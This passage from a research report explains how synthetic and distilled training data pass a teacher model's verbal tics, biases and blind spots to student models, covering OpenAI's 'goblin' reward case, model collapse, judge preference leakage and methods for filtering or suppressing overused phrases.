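This is the same as multiplying the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $k$. A small preference is enough to produce a sizeable $k$. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers and, when only one has the tic, picks that one three times out of four. If the tic is rare, about $2p$ of the pairs will contain it, and three-quarters of that is $1.5p$, so $k$ is about 1.5. The largest possible $k$ grows with the number of candidates. If a judge chooses from eight candidates and always picks one with the tic when there is one, a rare tic becomes about eight times as common in a single step.

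Shimabucoro and colleagues used this mechanism deliberately when they selected answers for low toxicity or varied vocabulary, but it works just as well when nobody intends it. Selecting answers for playfulness or warmth will favour any phrase that tends to occur in such answers, even if the judge doesn't respond to the phrase itself.

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure more directly. The model produces outputs (rollouts), a program gives each one a score (a reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because this repeats over many updates, even a slight preference in the scoring can add up.

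### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-documented public case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include it. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and the increases did not look alarming at the time.

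With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and this time the company found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the instructions for one of them, Nerdy, described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other responses.

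The instructions accounted for part of this, since a model told to be a playful mentor may well mention goblins. To look for a further cause, researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others from the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

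The remaining third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but reinforcement learning does not confine a habit to the condition that produced it. When researchers tracked the words during training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit had transferred. Such a transfer can matter a good deal even when the habit stays much rarer outside the Nerdy personality, because other settings accounted for 97.5 per cent of the traffic.

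OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain a tic, the tic becomes more common in rollouts, and developers then reuse those rollouts as SFT data for the model. The teacher in this loop is an earlier version of the student. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

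The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, the developers used a prompt instruction instead. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction told GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", and that it appeared twice.

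The case is good evidence that a reward can start a tic and that the tic can spread, but it is weaker evidence about SFT's role. OpenAI showed that the SFT data contained the words, but not how much they contributed. The increase in GPT-5.5 is consistent with reused rollouts passing the habit on, but the reward may also still have been acting on that model. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to fine-tune two copies of one model on the same data, with the creature words removed for one copy, and count how often each mentions goblins before any further reinforcement learning. OpenAI published no such experiment. It also changed the reward and the data together, so any later decline will not separate their effects either.

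### What repeated rounds do to a tic

The following model illustrates how much human-written data would be needed to limit a tic in a loop like this one. Both the model and its numbers were invented for this report.

A tic appears in a share $p_t$ of a model's answers. In each round, the model writes new training answers, and selection multiplies the odds of the tic by $k$. The developer mixes in a human share $h$, in which the tic occurs at a base rate $q$. The next model reproduces the mixture exactly, so

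$$p_{t+1} = (1-h)\,\frac{k p_t}{1-p_t+k p_t} + hq$$

Let the tic start at 0.1 per cent, the same rate as in human writing, and let $k$ be 1.5.

| Human share | Tic after 10 rounds | Tic in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.53% | 10.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.29% | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 0.19% | 0.20% |

The long-run values fall sharply between human shares of 0.3 and 0.4. While the tic is rare, the fraction in the equation is close to $kp_t$, which gives

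$$p_{t+1} \approx (1-h)k\,p_t + hq$$

Each round multiplies the existing tic by $(1-h)k$. If this factor is above 1, the tic grows until it is so common that selection has little left to favour. If it is below 1, the tic settles near $hq/(1-(1-h)k)$, a small multiple of the human rate. The change comes where $(1-h)k = 1$, so the threshold is

$$h = 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

The threshold depends only on the strength of the selection. It is about 9 per cent for $k = 1.1$, one-third for $k = 1.5$ and two-thirds for $k = 3$. If selection is neutral towards the tic, $k$ is 1 and the threshold is zero. Making the judge neutral towards the tic is therefore an alternative to adding human data, and is probably cheaper when the judge's preference is strong.

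The threshold also matters less than it appears to from the last column. With a human share of 0.3, the tic takes about 50 rounds to get halfway to its final level, and after ten rounds it is still less than twice as common as with a share of 0.4. A developer who trains one student on one teacher goes through only one round, in which human data dilutes the tic and there is no threshold. In that round the tic rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.15 per cent with no human data, 0.135 per cent with a share of 0.3 and 0.13 per cent with a share of 0.4.

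The model makes several simplifying assumptions. It keeps the preference $k$ the same in every round, though developers change their judges and notice when goblins appear. It assumes that the student matches the proportions in its data, but real students sometimes change in ways that couldn't be predicted from the data or the teacher. It also assumes that each round uses only the latest model's answers and new human ones. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that human examples counteract the tic in every kind of answer. If people answered only serious questions, a student could learn to leave goblins out of its serious answers but keep them in its jokes.

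### Model collapse

Research on repeated training has mostly been about model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of it. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in its data. Later, its outputs vary much less and bear little resemblance to the original data.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" lists three sources of error that build up when each model is trained on the previous model's output. A finite sample misses some rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. If a model writes 10,000 examples, something that occurs once in 50,000 will probably be absent. A student that copies the sample exactly gives it a probability of zero,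 and no later generation can bring it back. After enough generations, only one kind of output remains.

However, this kind of collapse does not change a habit's average frequency across runs. Shumailov and colleagues point out that an output's chance of being the one that survives equals its share of the original data. A tic that starts at 0.1 per cent would take over in one run out of a thousand and vanish in the other 999, so its average share would stay at 0.1 per cent. Chance can make a habit more frequent in a particular line of models, and is most likely to do so if the habit was already common. A rare tic that grows steadily, as the goblins did, requires some form of selection.

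In one language experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then predicted the next 64 tokens after each passage, and the next generation trained on those predictions. The first model, trained on real text, had a perplexity of 34 on a test set (perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so lower is better). When later generations saw no original data, perplexity rose by about 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly, but those models also trained for ten passes per round instead of five, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

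All of these predictions came from beam search, the method that had more than doubled the quotation marks in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. Some of the repetition may therefore come from beam search rather than recursive training. Penalising repetition did not help, because the models then produced less suitable continuations, which roughly doubled perplexity.

In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most earlier work had replaced the old data in each round, whereas in practice data accumulates. They trained small models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. In each round the latest model wrote new stories, which either replaced the previous data or were added to it. Replacing the data raised the test loss for every model, and raised it faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When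 the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. Because accumulation also leaves more data to train on, they ran a control in which the data grew at the same pace but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, but more slowly than with replacement.

There is a proof of why this happens for a simpler class of models. When new data replaces old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulates, the error added in round $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, and the total stays bounded because the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65. If the data grows but is purely synthetic, the added error is proportional to $1/i$, and the total grows without limit, but very slowly.

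GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that served as real data in this experiment. A fixed body of original text protected the models from collapse even though no person had written it. Such text does not reduce a teacher's tics, however, because an archive of GPT-4 stories preserves GPT-4's habits along with its variety.

Keeping old data does slow a favoured tic down. In the illustrative model above, suppose each round adds one batch of selected answers to a pool that began as a single batch of human text, and nobody throws anything away. While the tic is rare, its share $P_n$ of the pool after $n$ rounds follows

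$$P_n \approx P_{n-1}\,\frac{n+k}{n+1}$$

For $k = 1.5$, the tic's frequency grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. It reaches 0.26 per cent after ten rounds, compared with 5.5 per cent under replacement, and about 0.75 per cent after a hundred. It never stops rising, because the human batch makes up a shrinking share of the pool while the preference stays the same.

Later papers on collapse itself disagree in a similar way. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one result in which collapse persisted even with real data in the mixture, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. In a variant where models accumulate data but train on a subsample, the test error levelled off. *ForTIFAI* (2025) lowers the share of real data from 100 to 15 per cent over six stages and measures how many rounds pass before a model's performance drops below a set level. *Reviewing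 Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable with purely synthetic data, but cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. Part of the dispute is over the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided when the error stays within some limit, even if it ends higher than it started, while other researchers set a stricter standard.

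Any of these tests could have missed the goblins, because an average loss over thousands of tokens hardly changes when one word in ten thousand becomes three times as common. Selection is more closely linked to amplification. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists curation, the choice of which outputs to keep, among the factors that researchers have found to determine what survives in such a loop.

### Measured and asserted amplification

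Few studies have yet directly measured a habit growing from one generation of language models to the next. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) did so for gender stereotypes in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, they had it write new biographies and trained it further on those. They measured the gap between how reliably the model recognised men's and women's professions. A larger gap means, for instance, that it identifies female nurses more reliably than male ones.

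When each synthetic biography continued the first 30 tokens of a real one, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38, even though the human-written openings made up about half of the text. A control model trained only on human-written biographies stayed at about 11 to 13. The shifts mostly followed existing associations, with nurses drifting further towards women and professors towards men.

The result was different when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones as examples. The gap rose to 18.82 in the second round, then fell to 13.45 by the fifth. By then the model was choosing the right profession less often (71.66 per cent of the time, down from 80.05), and its score on a general knowledge test had dropped to about the level of guessing. The bias may have shrunk because the model had become worse at the task. A version that restarted from a fixed model in every round, taking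 only new data from its predecessor, ended with gaps of 17.92 and 18.90 for the two methods of writing. The data alone therefore accounts for much of the increase, even when damage can't build up in the model.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. This holds for the first round, when the gap widened and the knowledge score barely moved, but by the third round the knowledge score had fallen too. Perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and synthetic text is easier to predict, so the improvement means less than it seems to. The study also used only one very small model, and trained it with continued pretraining rather than SFT on answers to instructions.

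Textbooks and surveys often state the point more confidently. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that a student can show an "amplified, caricatured version of the teacher's social biases". The passage cites a general survey of bias in language models and a study of diversity in summaries of arguments, neither of which is an experiment comparing a student with its teacher. When Shimabucoro and colleagues made that comparison, social bias mostly fell. The claim may still be right for some teachers and some ways of selecting data, and the results of Proskurina and colleagues partly support it.

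## What does the student miss because the teacher never shows it?

A missing behaviour is harder to notice than an overused phrase, and a developer may only learn of it when users complain.

### Wrong answers and missing cases

A teacher's blind spots take two forms. Sometimes the teacher handles a case wrongly. If it keeps calling a function that a programming library has since removed, those answers become training targets and make the student more likely to write the same broken call. At other times the teacher never produces the case, so the student has no target to learn from. For example, GPT-3's grammar exercises hardly ever contained an error to find.

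When the training data has no prompts of some type, the student's behaviour on them depends on its base model and on what it generalises from other examples. If the prompts are present but the teacher never gives one kind of answer, training also makes that kind of answer less likely, because probabilities sum to one and raising the probability of the teacher's answers lowers that of the others.

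More data from the same teacher fixes neither form. If the teacher gets 30 per cent of some type of question wrong, a sample of 100 answers will contain roughly 25 to 35 wrong ones and a sample of 10,000 will contain close to 3,000. The larger sample only reproduces the error rate more exactly. Likewise, if a kind of answer makes up a share $q$ of the teacher's output, $N$ examples will contain about $qN$ answers of that kind. Increasing $N$ raises the count without changing the expected share, and if $q$ is zero the count stays at zero.

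Errors that vary at random are an exception. If the teacher answers the same question correctly seven times out of ten, a developer can sample several answers and keep the most common one. This does not help when the teacher makes the same mistake every time.

### A worked example

Suppose the best reply to an ambiguous request is to ask what the user meant, and that in 1,000 such cases the teacher asks once and people ask 100 times. The table gives the expected number of clarifying questions in several training sets made up entirely of ambiguous requests.

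| Training set | Examples | Clarifying questions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | 20,000 | 20 | 0.10% |
| Twice as many teacher's answers | 40,000 | 40 | 0.10% |
| 20,000 teacher's and 500 human answers | 20,500 | 70 | 0.34% |
| 40,000 teacher's and 500 human answers | 40,500 | 90 | 0.22% |
| 20,000 teacher's answers and 500 human clarifying questions | 20,500 | 520 | 2.5% |

The 500 ordinary human answers make up 2.4 per cent of the mixture and contain 50 of its 70 clarifying questions. But a student that matched the mixture would still ask a clarifying question in only one case in 290, compared with one in ten for people. For the student to ask in one case in 20, about half the mixture would have to be human-written. Adding human examples that show the missing behaviour works much better than adding typical ones, though adding more of the teacher's answers afterwards reduces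 the gain.

In practice most requests are clear. If one in 20 is ambiguous, the 20,000 synthetic examples contain 1,000 ambiguous requests and on average a single clarifying question, with a 37 per cent chance of none. The 500 human examples contain 25 ambiguous requests and two or three questions. A general-purpose human dataset of that size would therefore do little for this blind spot. (A real student may learn more from a few consistent examples than their share suggests, so these figures are a guide to the data and not a forecast of behaviour.)

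### A shortcut that did not get much worse

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested whether training on a teacher's mistakes entrenches them. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models often learn the shortcut of answering "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This usually works, but "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". MultiNLI, a large general dataset for the task, contains few examples where the shortcut fails. HANS, a separate test, consists of examples designed to catch models that rely on such shortcuts.

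Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on MultiNLI to classify sentence pairs and another to write new pairs. They then trained the classifier further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs, either model-written or taken from MultiNLI. They did this with six versions of the classifier, which had already seen between zero and 391,722 MultiNLI examples. They expected the synthetic pairs to raise scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS.

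This happened clearly only for the classifier that started with 20,000 examples. The classifier with the most initial training also lost a good deal on HANS, but its score did not fall steadily as the synthetic data grew, and Zhang and Pavlick call that result inconclusive. Still, in most settings the original data raised HANS scores more than synthetic data did, or lowered them less. On MultiNLI, the two were about equally useful once the training set was large enough.

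When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs so that word overlap always coincided with the label "follows", accuracy on the HANS traps fell towards zero. Their counts may explain why unselected synthetic data was much less harmful. Overlap was more common in synthetic pairs labelled "follows" than in MultiNLI pairs with that label (3.9 per cent against 1.6), but it was also about twice as common under the other two labels. With equal numbers of each label, about 91 per cent of the overlapping synthetic pairs would be labelled "follows", compared with 90 per cent in MultiNLI. The largest synthetic set would have contained about 90 counterexamples to the shortcut, roughly twice as many as a MultiNLI set of the same size.

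So this teacher did write the rare cases, although Zhang and Pavlick did not filter its pairs and some labels may be wrong. The teacher had also learned the task from the human dataset that its pairs were replacing, which makes this a favourable test for synthetic data. A general-purpose teacher may not have been trained on human examples of the case that matters.

### Grades from a harsher teacher

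In an essay-grading experiment, the teacher model gave the top mark too rarely. In *Cyborg Data*, North and Ormerod (2025) used 15,594 essays by American school pupils, which people had scored from 1 to 6. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of the essays, had it grade the rest, and trained two much smaller models on the human and Llama grades together. They repeated this with larger shares of human-graded essays, up to 90 per cent.

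The students' agreement with human scores was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. ELECTRA, the smaller student, scored 0.658 when trained only on the tenth of the essays graded by humans, 0.809 with the teacher's grades added, and 0.813 with human grades for every essay. ModernBERT, the other student, scored 0.799, 0.817 and 0.844. By this measure, combining human grades for a tenth of the essays with the teacher's grades worked nearly as well as using human grades for all of them.

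The teacher graded more harshly than people did, so average grades in the training data fell as the synthetic share rose. The average for economically disadvantaged pupils was 0.132 standard deviations below the human average when 90 per cent of the grades were synthetic, and 0.018 below when 10 per cent were. The figures for pupils with disabilities were almost identical. Top marks made up 2.3 per cent of the grades in the mostly synthetic data and 3.5 per cent in the mostly human data. North and Ormerod suggest that a teacher trained on few essays avoids high scores. That seems plausible, since a tenth of the essays would contain only about 55 top marks.

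The students did not become harsher overall. On the test essays, ModernBERT graded 0.165 standard deviations above the human average after training on the mostly synthetic data, and 0.081 above it after training on the human tenth alone. ELECTRA graded slightly below the human average, by almost the same amount in both cases. North and Ormerod do not explain how this fits with the lower grades in the training data, and they compare groups of pupils only on the training grades, not on the grades the students gave. This is another case in which a bias in the data did not pass to the student in any simple way. A developer who checked only the agreement scores would have missed the shift in the training grades.

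### Would a second teacher fill the gap?

A second teacher is useful to the extent that its gaps differ from the first's. Suppose the first teacher asks a clarifying question in 1 of 1,000 ambiguous cases and the second asks in 50. A set with 10,000 answers from each would contain 510 questions, a rate of 2.55 per cent. That is far higher than the rate from adding 500 ordinary human answers to 20,000 from the first teacher. If the second teacher also asked only once in 1,000 cases, including its answers would leave the rate at 0.1 per cent.

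Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that models' answers overlap a great deal. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries and sampled 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a program can score how similar two texts are, with identical texts scoring 1. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not add real diversity if their training overlaps.

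Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a proper baseline. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of about 0.11, and any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs passed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2 per cent for answers to the same prompt, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Their figure is two to three times as high, so some convergence remains after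 the correction. Neither group measured how similar human answers are, and people have also long compared time to a river.

Knowing how often each idea occurs is more useful for choosing a second teacher. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 metaphors for time written by 43 of the original models. About 90 per cent involved a river, and the next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5 per cent. A second teacher from this group would mostly add more rivers. A different prompt could bring out more of the rarer images. In tests on 15 other models and 12 topics, the strongest prompt rewordings cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 per cent. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers could not be classified.

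A developer could therefore try new instructions for the existing teacher before paying for another one, at least for behaviour that the teacher sometimes produces. It is uncertain how far these findings about metaphors apply to practical failures, because neither study tested whether models mishandle the same ambiguous requests. Two teachers can differ enough in style for a classifier to tell them apart and still both guess when they should ask for clarification. The teachers' origins may be a better guide to whether they share such failures. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because of distillation rather than independent reasoning. A second teacher trained on the first one's output is likely to share some of its gaps.

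### Why evaluation can miss the problem

An average score can easily hide a blind spot. If 5 per cent of test prompts are ambiguous, a student that mishandles every one of them loses at most five points. If the teacher wrote the test prompts, the test may not include any ambiguous ones. Zhang and Pavlick needed HANS because the ordinary MultiNLI test would not have revealed the shortcut.

The choice of judge can add to the problem. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a judge model tends to favour students trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts and fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another on two public benchmarks.

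Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. For a pair of teachers, the preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

The score is zero if the judges agree, and 20 per cent if each judge picks its own student 60 per cent of the time and the other student 40 per cent. The average scores over the two benchmarks were as follows.

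| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair judges, because the measure compares two judges with each other and cancels out any preference they share. If both rated a confident guess above a clarifying question, their leakage score would not show it.

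Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The leakage score was still 8.9 per cent when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, compared with 2.8 per cent for judges from older series. Replacing some of the synthetic data with human-written answers reduced the leakage roughly in proportion, and there was no threshold of synthetic data below which it disappeared. Leakage was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on subjective ones such as writing.

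The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, although a trained classifier correctly identified a student's teacher, out of three, 82.4 per cent of the time. In a separate test, having another model remove the style from the answers before judging cut the preference score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, so much of the preference seems to be for a familiar style. The experiment did not include a known blind spot, so we can only infer that a related judge will overlook one. That inference is reasonable, because a judge that would have guessed too is unlikely to mark a guess down.

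Later work supports the role of familiarity. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged one another's answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges, and the effect remained after accounting for human ratings. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61 per cent. The study did not include distilled students, but SFT moves a student's wording towards its teacher's, so the student's text would probably also be familiar to a judge related to the teacher.

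In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a small test for leakage and detected none. They trained two models on coaching examples for dental hygiene students, all written by Claude Sonnet 5, and checked whether a newer Claude judge became more favourable, relative to a control judge, as the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 3,800. The test could easily have missed a bias. Earlier work identified a student's teacher after only 32 examples, so any preference may already have been at full strength by 1,000. The comparison also included no student with a different teacher, and no dental expert had graded the answers.

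The judge bias that Hugging Face warned about with No Robots also applies here. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models rated their own feedback on students' work higher than experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. A developer who adds human examples to fill a gap may therefore see a model judge's score drop even if the answers have improved.

Using unrelated judges is a partial safeguard. *CoEval* (2026) describes an evaluation system that excludes judges from the same vendor as the model under test. That rule would still let a GPT judge grade a Qwen student trained on GPT-4o's answers, so a developer who wants to prevent leakage must also exclude the teacher's vendor.

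## Can the habits be filtered or rewritten out of the data?

A developer who knows a teacher's habits can try to remove them without new human writing, usually by deleting the examples that show a habit, stopping the teacher from producing it, rewriting the answers, or training the habit out of the student afterwards. These methods all work best on habits that someone has already noticed. Since 2025, researchers have also shown that a student can pick up some of its teacher's traits from data that contains no visible sign of them.

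### Deleting and rebalancing examples

The simplest filter deletes every training example that contains a phrase from a list, as OpenAI did with its creature words. This changes the proportions of what remains. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of the answers open with "Certainly" and 30 per cent with "Yes". If the "Certainly" answers are deleted, "Yes" then opens 75 per cent of the rest, a stronger tic than the one removed.

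Rebalancing is more careful. It keeps some of the examples, so that each phrase ends up at a chosen rate, such as its rate in human answers to the same prompts. But this can be expensive. To bring "Certainly" and "Yes" down to 10 per cent each, the developer would have to throw away seven of every eight examples. (For an opening word it is cheaper to cut the word and keep the rest of the answer, but cutting a phrase from the middle of a sentence usually breaks the sentence.)

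Filtering with a long list of phrases also discards many answers. If the list has 100 phrases and each occurs independently in 1 per cent of answers, the filter removes 63 per cent of them. Long answers are more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a listed phrase. If a listed phrase turns up at random every 300 words on average, about 72 per cent of 100-word answers pass the filter, but only 14 per cent of 600-word ones. The student then trains on mostly short answers and will probably write shorter ones itself.

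A filter based on a word list can't distinguish a tic from a legitimate use. An answer about weaving may need the word "tapestry", and deleting every answer that contains the word can leave the student with a gap in its knowledge of weaving that the teacher didn't have.

Other habits have no fixed wording to search for. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes adding question-and-answer pairs from search systems to the pretraining data. The answers repeated standard formats, including one for the ages of living people and another for people who had died. The report warns that such templates can influence the model's later behavior. A list of fixed phrases could easily miss them because the name and number change each time, though a more flexible search pattern might catch them.

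There is little direct evidence on what deletion achieves. OpenAI changed its reward at the same time as it added its filter, so its results don't isolate the filter's effect. Shimabucoro and colleagues selected answers by a score, not by phrases. The best measurements come from work that suppresses phrases in the model itself.

### Suppressing phrases as the model writes

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) first built a list of overused phrases for each model. They had each model write 2,000 pieces in response to creative writing prompts from Reddit, then compared how often each word and short phrase appeared there and in general human text, rather than in human answers to the same prompts. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in the human text, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with the small words removed) was 1,192 times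 as frequent. Ratios this large are imprecise, but the model clearly overuses "Elara". Models from the same family overuse similar phrases, while different families have different favourites, so one list will not work for every teacher.

The obvious way to suppress a phrase is to ban its first token, but this also blocks other words. If a tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" rules out every other word that starts with that token. Banning 8,000 phrases this way reduced Gemma's writing-quality score from about 68 out of 100 to 28.

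The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers the probability of that token, and chooses again. For a ban strength $s$ between 0 and 1, the new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

At intermediate strengths, the penalty still allows legitimate uses. Suppose the strength $s$ is 0.2 and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" starts with a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. The penalty divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely. A second rule discards any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so the sampler still writes "Tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 per cent of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when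 the prompt asked for them.

Paech and colleagues found that this backtracking cut generation speed by 69 per cent with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96 per cent with 8,000, so the same text takes roughly 3 or 25 times as long to write. They describe these as worst cases, since few applications need such long lists.

A developer could run the teacher with this sampler while it writes the training data, so the extra computation would be needed only once. This requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, which the provider of a proprietary model may not offer. The method also has the same weakness as deletion, because most of the probability taken from "Certainly" goes to "Yes". Paech and colleagues used the sampler to collect corrections and trained the original model on those, but they did not test a student trained on text written with the sampler.

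Each correction consists of an unfinished text, the token that would have begun a listed phrase, and several alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya". Final token preference optimisation (FTPO) trains the model to raise the scores of the alternatives relative to the rejected token. Once an alternative leads by a set margin, FTPO stops raising its relative score, and a penalty discourages changes to the scores of all other tokens. Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

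| Gemma 3 12B | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 |

FTPO removed most of the phrases with little harm to the writing, though when it targeted 2,000 phrases, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 59.0 to 55.9 per cent. It was less successful with Llama 3.3 70B, which was more sensitive to this kind of training. For that model, the researchers restricted the changes to the last layer and removed only 66 per cent of the phrases.

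FTPO needs its safeguards. When Paech and colleagues switched off the rule that stops training at the margin, the model lost 98 per cent of the listed phrases, but its writing quality fell sharply to 19.6. A tic is something the model is very likely to write, so removing it takes a large change, which can easily damage everything else the model does.

Both writing scores came from model judges, and the researchers call for human raters to repeat the measurements. They also tested only creative writing. An assistant's tics in technical answers might be harder to replace, because a technical sentence often has fewer acceptable alternatives than a princess's name in a story.

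### Unlearning and rewriting

An older proposal is unlearning, which trains the model to raise its loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour, usually with an added term to preserve the rest of its behaviour. In *Unveiling the Flaws*, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that the uniform format of synthetic question-and-answer pairs leads a model to overfit to that format and follow instructions less well. They reported that unlearning reversed this damage with fairly little compute and without lowering benchmark scores. The repeated answer formats in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* suggest that the problem persists two years later.

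Unlearning needs examples of what the model should forget, so someone has to identify the habit first, as with a word list.

In rewriting, a second model restates each of the teacher's answers, and the student trains on the restatements. This changes the whole style at once, including habits nobody has listed. It takes one extra model call per example and can introduce errors, especially where exact wording matters. The rewriting model also has its own style, so the student may learn that model's tics instead of the teacher's.

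Ordinary paraphrasing doesn't remove many of the habits, since Sun and colleagues' classifier still recognised the source of most paraphrased answers. That result shows only that a program can detect the remaining signal, but experiments on a stranger effect suggest that a student model sometimes learns from it too.

### A preference hidden in numbers

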